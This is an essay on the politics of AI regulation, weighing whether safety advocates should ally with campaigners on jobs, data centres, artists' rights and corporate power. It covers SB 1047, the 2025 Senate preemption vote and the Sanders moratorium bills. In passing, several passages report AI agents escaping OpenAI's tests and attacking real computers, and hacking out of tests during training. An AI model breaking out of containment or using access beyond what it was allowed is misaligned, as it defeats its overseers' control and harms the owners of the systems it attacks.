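The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit in Washington, is open about its interest in long-term risks, although its campaigns might look deceptive. According to the Wikipedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*, it launched advertisements about advanced AI in June 2025 with different messages for different political audiences, and in March 2026 it set up JobLoss.ai, a website about lost jobs. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes its head of communications, Peyton Hornberger, describing "two big buckets" of concern, one for acute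 harms and one for existential and long-term threats. It is normal in politics for advocates to choose which of their real concerns to mention first, but deceptive to give a reason they do not believe.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is more worried about manufactured support in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. That summer, 99 senators had voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht thinks opposition to the ban succeeded because senators believed it came from ordinary voters. If safety groups had first spent money organising the populist right, the ban's supporters could have called the opposition staged. He says administration officials were already watching who funded safety advocacy and could come to dismiss even people who would have objected anyway.

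Opponents do accuse regulators of serving a hidden cause. Josh Vlasto, spokesman for an AI industry political fund, portrayed the New York legislator Alex Bores as a tool of effective altruism, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. But Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which is openly about the safety of frontier models, so the accusation did not depend on any change of message. Leicht's account of the Senate vote is a good reason to value genuine support, but it does not show that legislators or voters have trusted anyone less for adding a second concern.

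### Support for the wrong remedy

In December 2022, digital artists staged a mass protest against AI images on ArtStation, a website where they show their work, and some people began raising money to lobby for stricter copyright law. A few people who feared existential risk from AI considered joining them, since anything that slowed AI might help. Matthew Barnett, who shared that fear, argued against joining.

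Barnett rejected the idea, which Kaufman would later use, that a single lever controls AI progress. AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and a limit on one of them leaves developers free to advance with the others. They would then build a different kind of AI, which might be harder to align, instead of the same kind a few years later. If courts or legislators allowed companies to train only on works in the public domain, the resulting model might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, because copyrights from that period have expired. Alignment researchers might also be unable to get particular data they needed. Barnett thought these problems could outweigh the benefit of a delay.

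He also worried that progress might jump if the restrictions ended, because the other ingredients would have kept improving, and that a badly designed law might be very hard to replace. He did not object to people who told the artists that their own reason for wanting a delay was different. But he thought it might be mildly dishonest to promote the artists' policies just to gain time, and better to ask for regulation explicitly because of the risk of extinction.

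Nobody has tested the claim about alignment data. Barnett's example is also extreme, because the licensing schemes many creators want would let developers keep using copyrighted works if they paid for them. An alignment researcher would have higher costs but could still get most of the data. His more general point, that a rule can slow AI without making it safer, does not depend on the example.

Barnett made an exception for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. Helping friendly groups to pass poorly designed rules would then be "desperate, but sensible", he wrote. Nearly four years have passed since, and Amodei expects dangerous capabilities within months. Anyone who accepts that forecast has a reason, on Barnett's terms, to be less choosy about allies. Barnett has since co-founded a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

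Bans on new data centres are a larger example of support going to the wrong remedy. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state delays AI progress by perhaps 5 to 10 hours. Frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. He fears that voters will still see a construction ban as the toughest position on AI. A politician who supported one could then take credit for it, and a later bill on frontier models would seem unnecessary.

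This could happen, but Masley calls his view uncertain and gives no example of a legislature dropping a safety bill for this reason. California and New York both passed frontier safety laws in 2025 while local opposition to data centres was growing.

The national moratorium that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 is harder to judge. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with warnings about both jobs and extinction, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had met a long list of conditions. One condition is federal approval of AI products before release, partly to protect "the future of humanity". Others are preventing job displacement, protecting households from higher electricity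 bills and letting communities reject a data centre. Because Congress would have to meet every condition, a law on catastrophic risk alone would not end the freeze.

The bill keeps these purposes separate, which makes it a coalition's bill, but people describing it have been less careful. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls it a pause in "the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity", although developers could keep training models in their existing data centres. Daly's (2026) Associated Press report, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, opens by saying that the safeguards would protect workers, consumers and the environment, without mentioning extinction.

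*Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a post by someone who shares Sanders's fear of superintelligence, predicts that even a full year's freeze might delay frontier capabilities by only months. The post also warns that the proposal would tie safety to weak environmental arguments and to one side of politics. Masley is more open to a national freeze if it comes with strict export controls. The Sanders bill includes a version of these controls, a ban on exporting AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The bill therefore does not ignore catastrophic risk, though its test before release would come too late for a model that escapes during training.

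Supporters of the freeze would probably disagree about when to lift it. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) announces a national campaign with the slogan "No New Data Centers!" Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) argues for a moratorium as leverage to win democratic control of AI. Brad Carson, who runs a group that favours AI safeguards, called Sanders's approach "plan B" in a report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If Congress offered strong rules on frontier models in return for allowing new construction, Carson might well accept while Food & Water Watch refused.

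### How movements drift

Leicht expects that the founders of a popular safety movement would be unable to direct it. Few people would join because of complicated arguments about loss of control, so organisers would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. People who joined because of those fears would bring their own priorities.

A movement can survive such differences if it has one lasting demand. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with many different grievances around a single policy, but its supporters could not easily transfer their energy to another issue afterwards. Leicht argues that AI safety has no such lasting demand because the useful policies keep changing. He says a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, or around that period's computing thresholds would have unworkable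 demands today.

Progress is also hard to see, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, which lets them move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht thinks members would therefore cling to old demands or turn to easier causes, and that the movement would become "an everything bagel of populist commitments".

Part of this argument has strong support, because the policies that experts request do change quickly. Anthropic, for example, went from favouring disclosure laws to wanting the government to be able to block models in only a few years. The best example of a movement drifting from its original aims is Humans First, a conservative group that began as an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety. Its new chair, the former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer, said that the "monster of social media" and a lack of regulation had inspired her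 to get involved, according to The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026). Her motives differ from those of people who fear a rogue superintelligence. But she may still pursue the group's old aims, and one group is not much evidence about movements in general.

Leicht would prefer several narrow organisations, each speaking for a particular group such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Narrow organisations are harder to capture, and their mistakes would do less damage to the reputation of safety experts. Yet he recommends them partly because the public would not see them as mainly concerned with safety, and says they would provide "cloud cover" in policy fights. If safety donors paid for them, they would be open to the charge of manufactured support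 that he warns about. They could avoid it by disclosing their funding and campaigning only for things their members want.

### When critics treat every objection as one panic

Opponents of regulation conflate the concerns too. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng groups exaggerated fears about data centres and job losses together as propaganda, and compares them to the fear of nuclear power that oil companies encouraged. He admits that job loss is a real problem. But evidence that data centres use resources efficiently does not show how many people will lose their jobs.

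Other writers attribute the objections to the feelings of the people who raise them. joshdmay thinks that anxiety about income and status leads intellectuals and artists to use whatever argument against AI they can find. Even Masley, who wants people to treat opponents as intelligent friends, calls the data-centre backlash a minor "mass moral panic". These writers may describe some people's motives fairly, but an anxious illustrator can still be right that a company copied her drawings.

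Sympathetic observers can also merge the concerns. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats local disputes over land as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. Masley disagrees, citing a poll by the news site Heatmap. Very few opponents of data centres, asked to explain their opposition in their own words, mentioned anything like the case for AI safety. The poll is good evidence against counting them as supporters of the safety argument, but it does not rule out that they worry about jobs.

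Campaigners may raise a strong objection and a weak one at the same meeting. More than a hundred people spoke against a proposed data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025, and almost two-thirds of them mentioned water. Understanding AI argues that the general fear about water is exaggerated, but confirms that data centres use a lot of electricity and that other customers sometimes pay for grid upgrades. An official who dismissed the opposition as a panic about water would have missed the complaint about bills.

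## The case for starting from harms already happening

Many critics of the AI industry think regulation should rest on documented harms instead of predictions of extinction. The victims of these harms can identify themselves and say what they lost. A household that pays more for electricity because of a nearby data centre, for example, can show a legislator the bill. Investigators can observe the damage and check later whether a rule has reduced it, and courts and agencies can often act under existing laws. A debate about superintelligence, by contrast, depends heavily on what the companies building it choose to reveal, which lets them set the agenda.

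These critics usually have the everyday concerns in mind, along with bias, fraud and surveillance. But a legislator who insisted on documented harm would have to set aside most forecasts of mass unemployment and count the safety incident in which agents escaped from OpenAI's tests and attacked real computers. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks such as economic upheaval, yet much of that upheaval is also a prediction.

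### AI ethics and AI safety

The argument became prominent in 2023, when an older split between two fields turned into a public quarrel. Researchers in "AI ethics" worked mainly on existing systems and their effects on bias, privacy, misinformation, intellectual property and energy use. Researchers in "AI safety" worked mainly on how people could keep control of systems that rivalled them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, had thought the two terms meant roughly the same thing. Häggström (2024) recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that Aaronson soon learned the two communities "despise each other".

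Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with the safety side, expected ethics and safety researchers to be equally hostile to each other's work. He found that ethics researchers often wanted talk of existential risk to stop, while safety researchers rarely objected to work on ethics. This may only mean that the safety side was getting the attention and had less to complain about.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They accepted that AI's recent progress might have made extinction more likely, but thought a "rogue human" using AI could do anything a rogue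 AI could do, and much sooner. They also believed most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could predict. They argued that any company leaders among the signatories who really thought the danger was immediate should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments.

Lazar and colleagues also objected that the executives who signed were in the best position to use AI to gain wealth and power, and that their proposed regulations would strengthen that position. The three writers wanted institutions that would reduce existing harms and be ready for new ones. In their view, extreme risks could be part of the discussion but should not dominate it.

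Their argument about urgency is now weaker than their argument about power. Amodei expects dangerous capabilities within months, and while critics may doubt his forecast, the summer's escapes are harder to discount. Their point about rogue humans still holds, but because misuse can also be catastrophic, that point supports some rules on frontier developers. Narayanan remains sceptical of superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were nothing like a separate species.

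### Who counts as an expert

Philip Ball first responded to Coxon by attacking the 10 percent estimate. A month later, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that the real objection is to the framing, not the probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and by a political culture that is poor at questioning technologists. Journalists therefore assumed that the people who build AI must know best what it will do. Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender, who complained about how journalists decided who was an expert.

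Someone who trains models may know a lot about how they behave but very little about epidemics, labour markets or how governments respond to a crisis. Marcus made a similar distinction between what Coxon was in a position to know, such as what his colleagues believed, and what was outside his expertise. But Ball goes too far in treating the extinction story as something the industry imposed. The companies may have amplified the story, but they did not invent it. Ball's own history of the idea includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings and a recent book by the leaders of a non-profit research institute.

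### Enforcing the laws that exist

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, is more interested in what governments could do now. He has a stake in this, since he found his own works in AI training data in 2022 and is now co-counsel in eight of the 142 American lawsuits over such copying. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) argues that the federal government could already use existing laws against AI companies, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking, but that it lacks officials willing to bring charges. Until that changes, he considers any further law "an empty gesture".

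Butterick also thinks extinction scenarios lead to no realistic policy. He calls the habit of imagining them the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer in the *Terminator* films. He accepts that AI systems can hack their way out of a test, because it has already happened, but he doubts that they will design a supervirus. To make his point he goes through several proposals from an opinion article in The New York Times:

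- **A global ban on AI research.** No technology has ever faced such a ban in advance. Nuclear treaties came after decades of competition and did not require complete disarmament. A ban would not affect powerful models that people can already download, and no country would willingly make itself poorer while its rivals carried on.
- **An agency to investigate AI accidents.** The American agency that investigates air crashes is useful largely because a separate one, the Federal Aviation Administration, writes and enforces safety rules. An investigator without a regulator would have little influence.
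- **Public monitoring of training runs.** The government manages the airspace, so information about flights is public by default. Private companies train models in private data centres, and forcing them to publish the details would be legally difficult.

The point about air crashes is an argument for an AI regulator, which Amodei asked for in June. Fear of catastrophe has also led California and New York to adopt at least one modest, workable rule, a duty to report serious incidents. Existing law has gaps, too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is aimed mainly at people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove knowledge or intent by a company whose AI agents chose their own targets.

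Butterick's complaint about enforcement is stronger, and it applies to every concern about AI. A federal law on frontier AI would depend on the same federal officials who, he says, do not enforce existing laws. Private lawsuits like his can proceed without a willing prosecutor, but only if a victim has a claim the courts recognise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also wants existing agencies to do more. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

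### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Some critics of extinction warnings accuse executives of distracting the public on purpose, but the distraction argument does not depend on intent. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that whatever the executives believe, their warnings are a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The left is divided on this. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published the same day, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation, a left-wing magazine, to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

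A warning can be convenient for a company and still fail to distract anybody, so Lennard's version needs evidence about its effects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from press articles and blog posts so that they could test each part:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
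2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is the entirely empirical claim that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is mostly empirical, because it depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues asked the same three questions about each effect.

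| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from current harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it does. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. The money could help with both |
| Executives dominate debate and ask for self-regulation | Partly. Academics, politicians and others are also prominent | Probably not. Executives were already powerful | Possibly |
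| Companies frame discussion around future risks | Limited evidence. Google reacted quickly to its biased image generator | Companies seem to use other tactics, such as restricting what staff can disclose | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Apparently not. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | The same governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

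They judged the argument largely unsupported, though they allowed that some distraction was possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Some of the evidence is now out of date. Since that veto, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and the Trump administration has revoked a Biden order that the philosophers cited as evidence of attention to current harms. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly backed a slowdown because of future dangers. These events make the claims about companies and politicians more plausible than they were when Swoboda and colleagues examined them, although a legislature can pass a law on frontier models without neglecting other issues.

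The second premise holds only if attention is limited. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 20 about extinction and 80 about other harms. If it publishes 50 on extinction and keeps the same total, the articles on other harms fall to 50. But if a dramatic warning makes readers more interested in AI generally, the total might rise to 150, leaving 100 articles on other harms. Häggström points out that either can happen in principle, so we need evidence to determine which one does.

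Even if talk of extinction does distract people, concluding that it should stop requires another premise, that the neglected harms matter more than the danger receiving the attention. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, has called existential risk a "ghost story". Any attention it takes is wasted if she is right, but some distraction may be justified if she is wrong. Häggström thinks whether she is right matters even more than whether one field crowds out the other, and complains that critics seldom explain why they think the risk is negligible.

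### Whose attention?

Distraction could affect individuals, institutions, funders or legislators, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. Individuals are the easiest to study. Häggström describes a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who first heard about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing AI ethics problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since run survey experiments on a similar question.

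For evidence about institutions, Häggström and Swoboda et al. both rely on a 2023 study by Grunewald. It used measures such as Google searches and the funding of ethics organisations to track the field of AI ethics after that spring's publicity about extinction. The field seemed to gain attention and resources over the rest of the year. However, the recent release of ChatGPT had made every aspect of AI more prominent, and ethics might have gained even more without the extinction warnings.

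Funders are more likely to face a direct trade-off, because a foundation with a fixed budget can't spend the same money twice. But a donor who cares only about extinction might never have funded work on bias anyway. The general growth that Grunewald found doesn't show how any single funder divided its money.

The claim about legislators matters most for regulation, and it rests mostly on a sequence of events. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, says that government documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to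 weaken much of the EU's AI Act, which deals largely with current harms.

This shows that a powerful official had heard talk of existential risk, but not that it changed her position on the Act. She could have wanted a weaker law to help European companies compete. A bill on current harms that lost votes or legislative time to a bill on future risks would be better evidence, but neither Kayser-Bril nor Lennard gives an example.

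### The capture charge

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her work on AI's harms, accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing faulty systems as "superintelligent" and lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). She calls this regulatory capture, which means rules shaped to benefit the firms they are supposed to restrain. The interview took place two days after President Trump and leading AI executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed a set of voluntary safety standards (Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026).

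People use "capture" for two suspicions. Gebru thinks companies want weak rules that keep them out of court. Others think companies want strict rules that only the biggest firms can meet, which would keep out competitors. Voluntary standards fit the first suspicion much better than the second. In either case, a rule is capture only if it serves the company at the public's expense. A company's support for a rule isn't enough to show this, because the company and the public may both benefit.

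In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) responds to the second suspicion and to claims that the warnings are meant to raise share prices or distract from issues such as plagiarism and water use. He calls all of these stories "clearly false", partly because experts outside the companies share the concern. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, now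 sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Alexander says outside experts are just as concerned as those inside the companies, but his survey figures do not compare the two groups. Independent experts also disagree with one another. Marcus told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, and Gebru and Narayanan are sceptical too. But Alexander does not need them all to agree, because if many people with nothing to sell believe in the danger, the companies cannot have made it up to sell their products.

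He also shows that Amodei's concern is older than his company. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a conversation that fills 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that a coalition of AI developers could prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking how they could raise more money, so at least one senior executive did not then see safety as a good way to sell AI. This history is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says. Karpf also believes he does, although he does not trust Altman or Musk in the same way.

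Alexander adds that a plot of this kind would be very stupid. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that frightening the public is likely to bring more regulation, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Kayser-Bril uses the contrast with those companies to argue that AI companies have found a new strategy. Lennard suspects that the warnings attract investment, but mentions that AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings. The fall is evidence against the view that the warnings were meant to raise share prices quickly, but it does not rule out a longer-term benefit.

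### When a sincere warning is also good for business

None of this shows whose interests the warnings serve. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, but Serazio (2026) replies in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement, whether or not anyone intends it to. OpenAI and Anthropic were hoping for trillion-dollar stock market flotations at the time. Serazio, who studies media, has examined more than seventy AI commercials but has not measured whether extinction warnings increase sales.

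Karpf is more concerned with the rules themselves. He argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make the whole industry adopt practices that Anthropic already follows, giving it an advantage over rivals who had to catch up. But a company that sincerely believed in its safety practices would also adopt them first and then recommend them to everyone else, so the proposals are consistent with both sincerity and self-interest.

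A more revealing test is whether Amodei supports measures that could seriously harm Anthropic. His November principles do better on this test than Gebru's description suggests, because they would expose Anthropic to government vetoes and lawsuits. They cover only frontier companies, so they would do little to keep out small competitors, though they could still seriously hinder a company trying to catch up with Anthropic.

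Capture can also happen after a good law has passed. Karpf asks who would pay the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If AI companies or their investors matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend financially on the people they were supposed to judge. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much for similar work, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Requiring companies to have evaluators would not by itself solve this problem, but a government could reduce it by paying them from an industry levy and barring them for several years from working for the companies they had inspected.

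## The case for campaigning on all the concerns together

People who agree on little else about AI often suspect that its developers will end up writing their own rules. Some campaigners think this shared suspicion is enough to unite them. They argue that a few companies, racing one another with little oversight, are causing the problems that artists and people living near data centres complain about, as well as the danger of catastrophe. Limits on those companies, in their view, would help with all three. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls this "a fight about power, not progress".

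### Futerman's shared battle

Gideon Futerman made an early version of this case in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. His own field was solar geoengineering, which studies ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. He was writing for both the ethics and the safety camps, at a time when many of their members refused to talk to each other. His argument has five steps:

1. AI systems harm people only because developers choose to build them and give them power. If companies stopped developing AI and everyone stopped using it, the existential dangers and the ordinary harms would both end.
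2. A handful of companies make those choices for everybody, and almost nobody can overrule them. Futerman considers this unaccountable power the root cause of the harm.
3. The cause is the same whether AI is a "stochastic parrot", a critics' name for a system that only imitates its training text, or close to superintelligence. In the first case, companies use promises about future AI to excuse the damage their products do now. In the second, they gamble with everyone's lives.
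4. Both camps therefore have reason to slow or stop the research, cool the hype and demand much more public scrutiny.
5. They should campaign together for measures that curb the companies, including controls on computing power, competition law, liability for what models produce, and copyright lawsuits.

Campaigning together wouldn't require anyone to change their mind about which harm is worst. Futerman thought ethics researchers had been better at countering hype, while the safety camp brought urgency and a reason to regulate research as well as finished products. He was encouraged by the example of geoengineering, which he said much smaller coalitions had held back for at least a decade.

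The first step is true of any technology, so the argument depends mostly on the second. If a public agency with no rivals built frontier AI instead, its data centres would still need water, employers would still replace staff with its models, and its researchers would still not know how to control a superintelligence. Racing leaves less time to deal with these problems, and the companies' political influence makes them harder to fix, but neither fully causes any of them.

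Measures that curb AI companies can also work against each other. Breaking up a dominant developer might please people who fear concentrated power, but it would create more competitors and perhaps speed up the race between them. Barnett's warning that copyright limits could make AI harder to align is another example.

Futerman is more convincing about research. He argued that rules on finished products would not be enough, because research gives companies the money and influence to get dangerous products released. The escapes of summer 2026 happened during testing, which gives people who fear catastrophe an even better reason to agree with him.

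One objection in the discussion of his essay was that members of a broad alliance would avoid saying true things that might put off their partners. The reply was that partners also bring knowledge that a small group lacks. Both can be true, and which matters more probably depends on whether the partners are willing to correct each other in public.

### Why safety advocates might need allies

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 essay in Transformer, makes the more practical argument that safety advocates cannot win alone. For years they preferred to persuade researchers, executives and officials in private. Meanwhile Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, reported raising more than $75 million. Safety advocates are unlikely to outspend the industry, so they need votes, and most voters have other worries. In a 2025 poll by Seismic,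 every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

Alex McCoy, who heads the left coalition at Humans First, told Transformer that Congress is bound to legislate on AI and that whichever constituencies have organised will shape the result. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these "symptoms" of the power of unaccountable billionaires, which he says people who fear extinction have also been trying to fight. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and fears extinction above all, thinks advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

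The same poll could support the opposite conclusion. If most new recruits rank extinction last, they may let a negotiator drop it first, which is what Leicht fears. Transformer answers that existential risk may need a coalition to be considered at all. But California and New York had already passed laws on frontier models by then, so this answer applies better to Congress than to the states. Transformer also concedes that there are no hard numbers showing that a more diverse movement would find it easier to pass laws.

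The essay's second argument is about violence. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk. Transformer suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because safety advocates had raised the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear into political action. One attack is little evidence for this. A larger movement would also find it harder to control what its members say. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

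### Performers and SB 1047

Groups with different concerns backed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, which would have required the largest developers to take precautions against disasters such as a pandemic or a severe cyberattack. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) published letters of support from three organisations that do not normally work on such risks. The table compares them with the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill.

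| Partner | Its usual concern | Why it backed SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA, a performers' union with 160,000 members | Digital copies of performers, and fake pornographic images of them | Its members had already met some of AI's dangers and wanted safeguards against larger ones |
| National Organization for Women | Women's rights, including protection from deepfakes | Disasters would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, and the bill would help hold large technology companies to account |
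| Fund Her, a political committee | Electing progressive women | Lawmakers had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake |
| Center for AI Safety | Catastrophic risk | It wanted the safeguards themselves |

More than 125 actors, directors and musicians signed an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. They thanked him for signing two bills on digital replicas but wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone", according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as marketing, yet supported the bill because he thought the billionaires in charge were causing real risks. The actor Mark Ruffalo, who signed the letter, said in a statement that it made sense to set guardrails before the harm occurred, according to the Los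 Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024).

These supporters kept their reasons distinct, but the union was less careful in its letter. Its lobbyist, Shane Gusman, described fake nude images of members and then called SB 1047 "a measured first step", although the bill did not deal with such images. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, explained the position better to Variety, saying that performers had experienced one danger of AI first-hand and that this bill covered only the very powerful systems that could cause a mass disaster.

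Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September, calling it the wrong way to address a real problem. He signed a separate bill, AB 2013, which makes developers disclose whether they trained on copyrighted work. A group of organisations had asked him in a single letter to sign both. Artists and performers got three laws, while the safety side got famous supporters and much publicity but no law. Some of the celebrities felt that Newsom had "played them" by signing the digital replica bills with such fanfare.

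A governor can give one part of a coalition what it wants and refuse the rest, especially if each partner also has its own bill. There is no evidence that the performers gave up SB 1047 in exchange for their own bills. But their union backed SB 1047 only after the legislature had passed it, too late to make the bills depend on one another. A year later, California passed SB 53, a milder law on frontier models. The performers' campaign may have helped it pass, and so may the experts Newsom promised to consult after vetoing SB 1047.

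### The Senate vote of July 2025

A coalition needs less agreement to stop a law than to pass one. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large budget bill. This was an attempt at pre-emption, in which a national law prevents states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject.

The campaign group Demand Progress led more than 140 organisations against the ban, according to Truthout (2025). *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) describes its signatories as committed to civil rights, consumer protection and responsible innovation. Tech Oversight's *Plot to Thwart State A.I. Laws Draws Condemnation From All Corners* (2025) collects other criticism, including a complaint that the ban would sacrifice children, older people, start-ups and small businesses to the biggest technology companies. Environmental campaigners objected to the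 fossil-fuel plants that power AI data centres.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise on a shorter ban and led the effort to remove the ban entirely. She was concerned about children's safety online and the musicians protected by her state's ELVIS Act. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted against it once he had lost.

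The partners wanted to protect different state laws, some of which did not yet exist. Safety advocates wanted states to be free to regulate frontier developers, and they benefited a great deal from the ban's defeat without persuading their partners to worry about extinction. California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act later that year, and the ban could have kept either state from enforcing its law for a decade. But a group that defends a state's right to pass AI laws may not support a particular law on frontier models, so the vote is weak evidence that the same coalition could pass one.

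### An environmental group and superintelligence

Food & Water Watch, the environmental organisation behind the "No New Data Centers!" campaign, had earlier asked other groups to support a national moratorium on data centre construction, citing harm to communities, families, health and the environment. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, it also began asking its supporters to lobby for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

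According to Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would also oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities.

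The organisation went further on 13 November, when *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) called on political leaders to take control because advanced AI threatens "our economy, democracy, and our planet".

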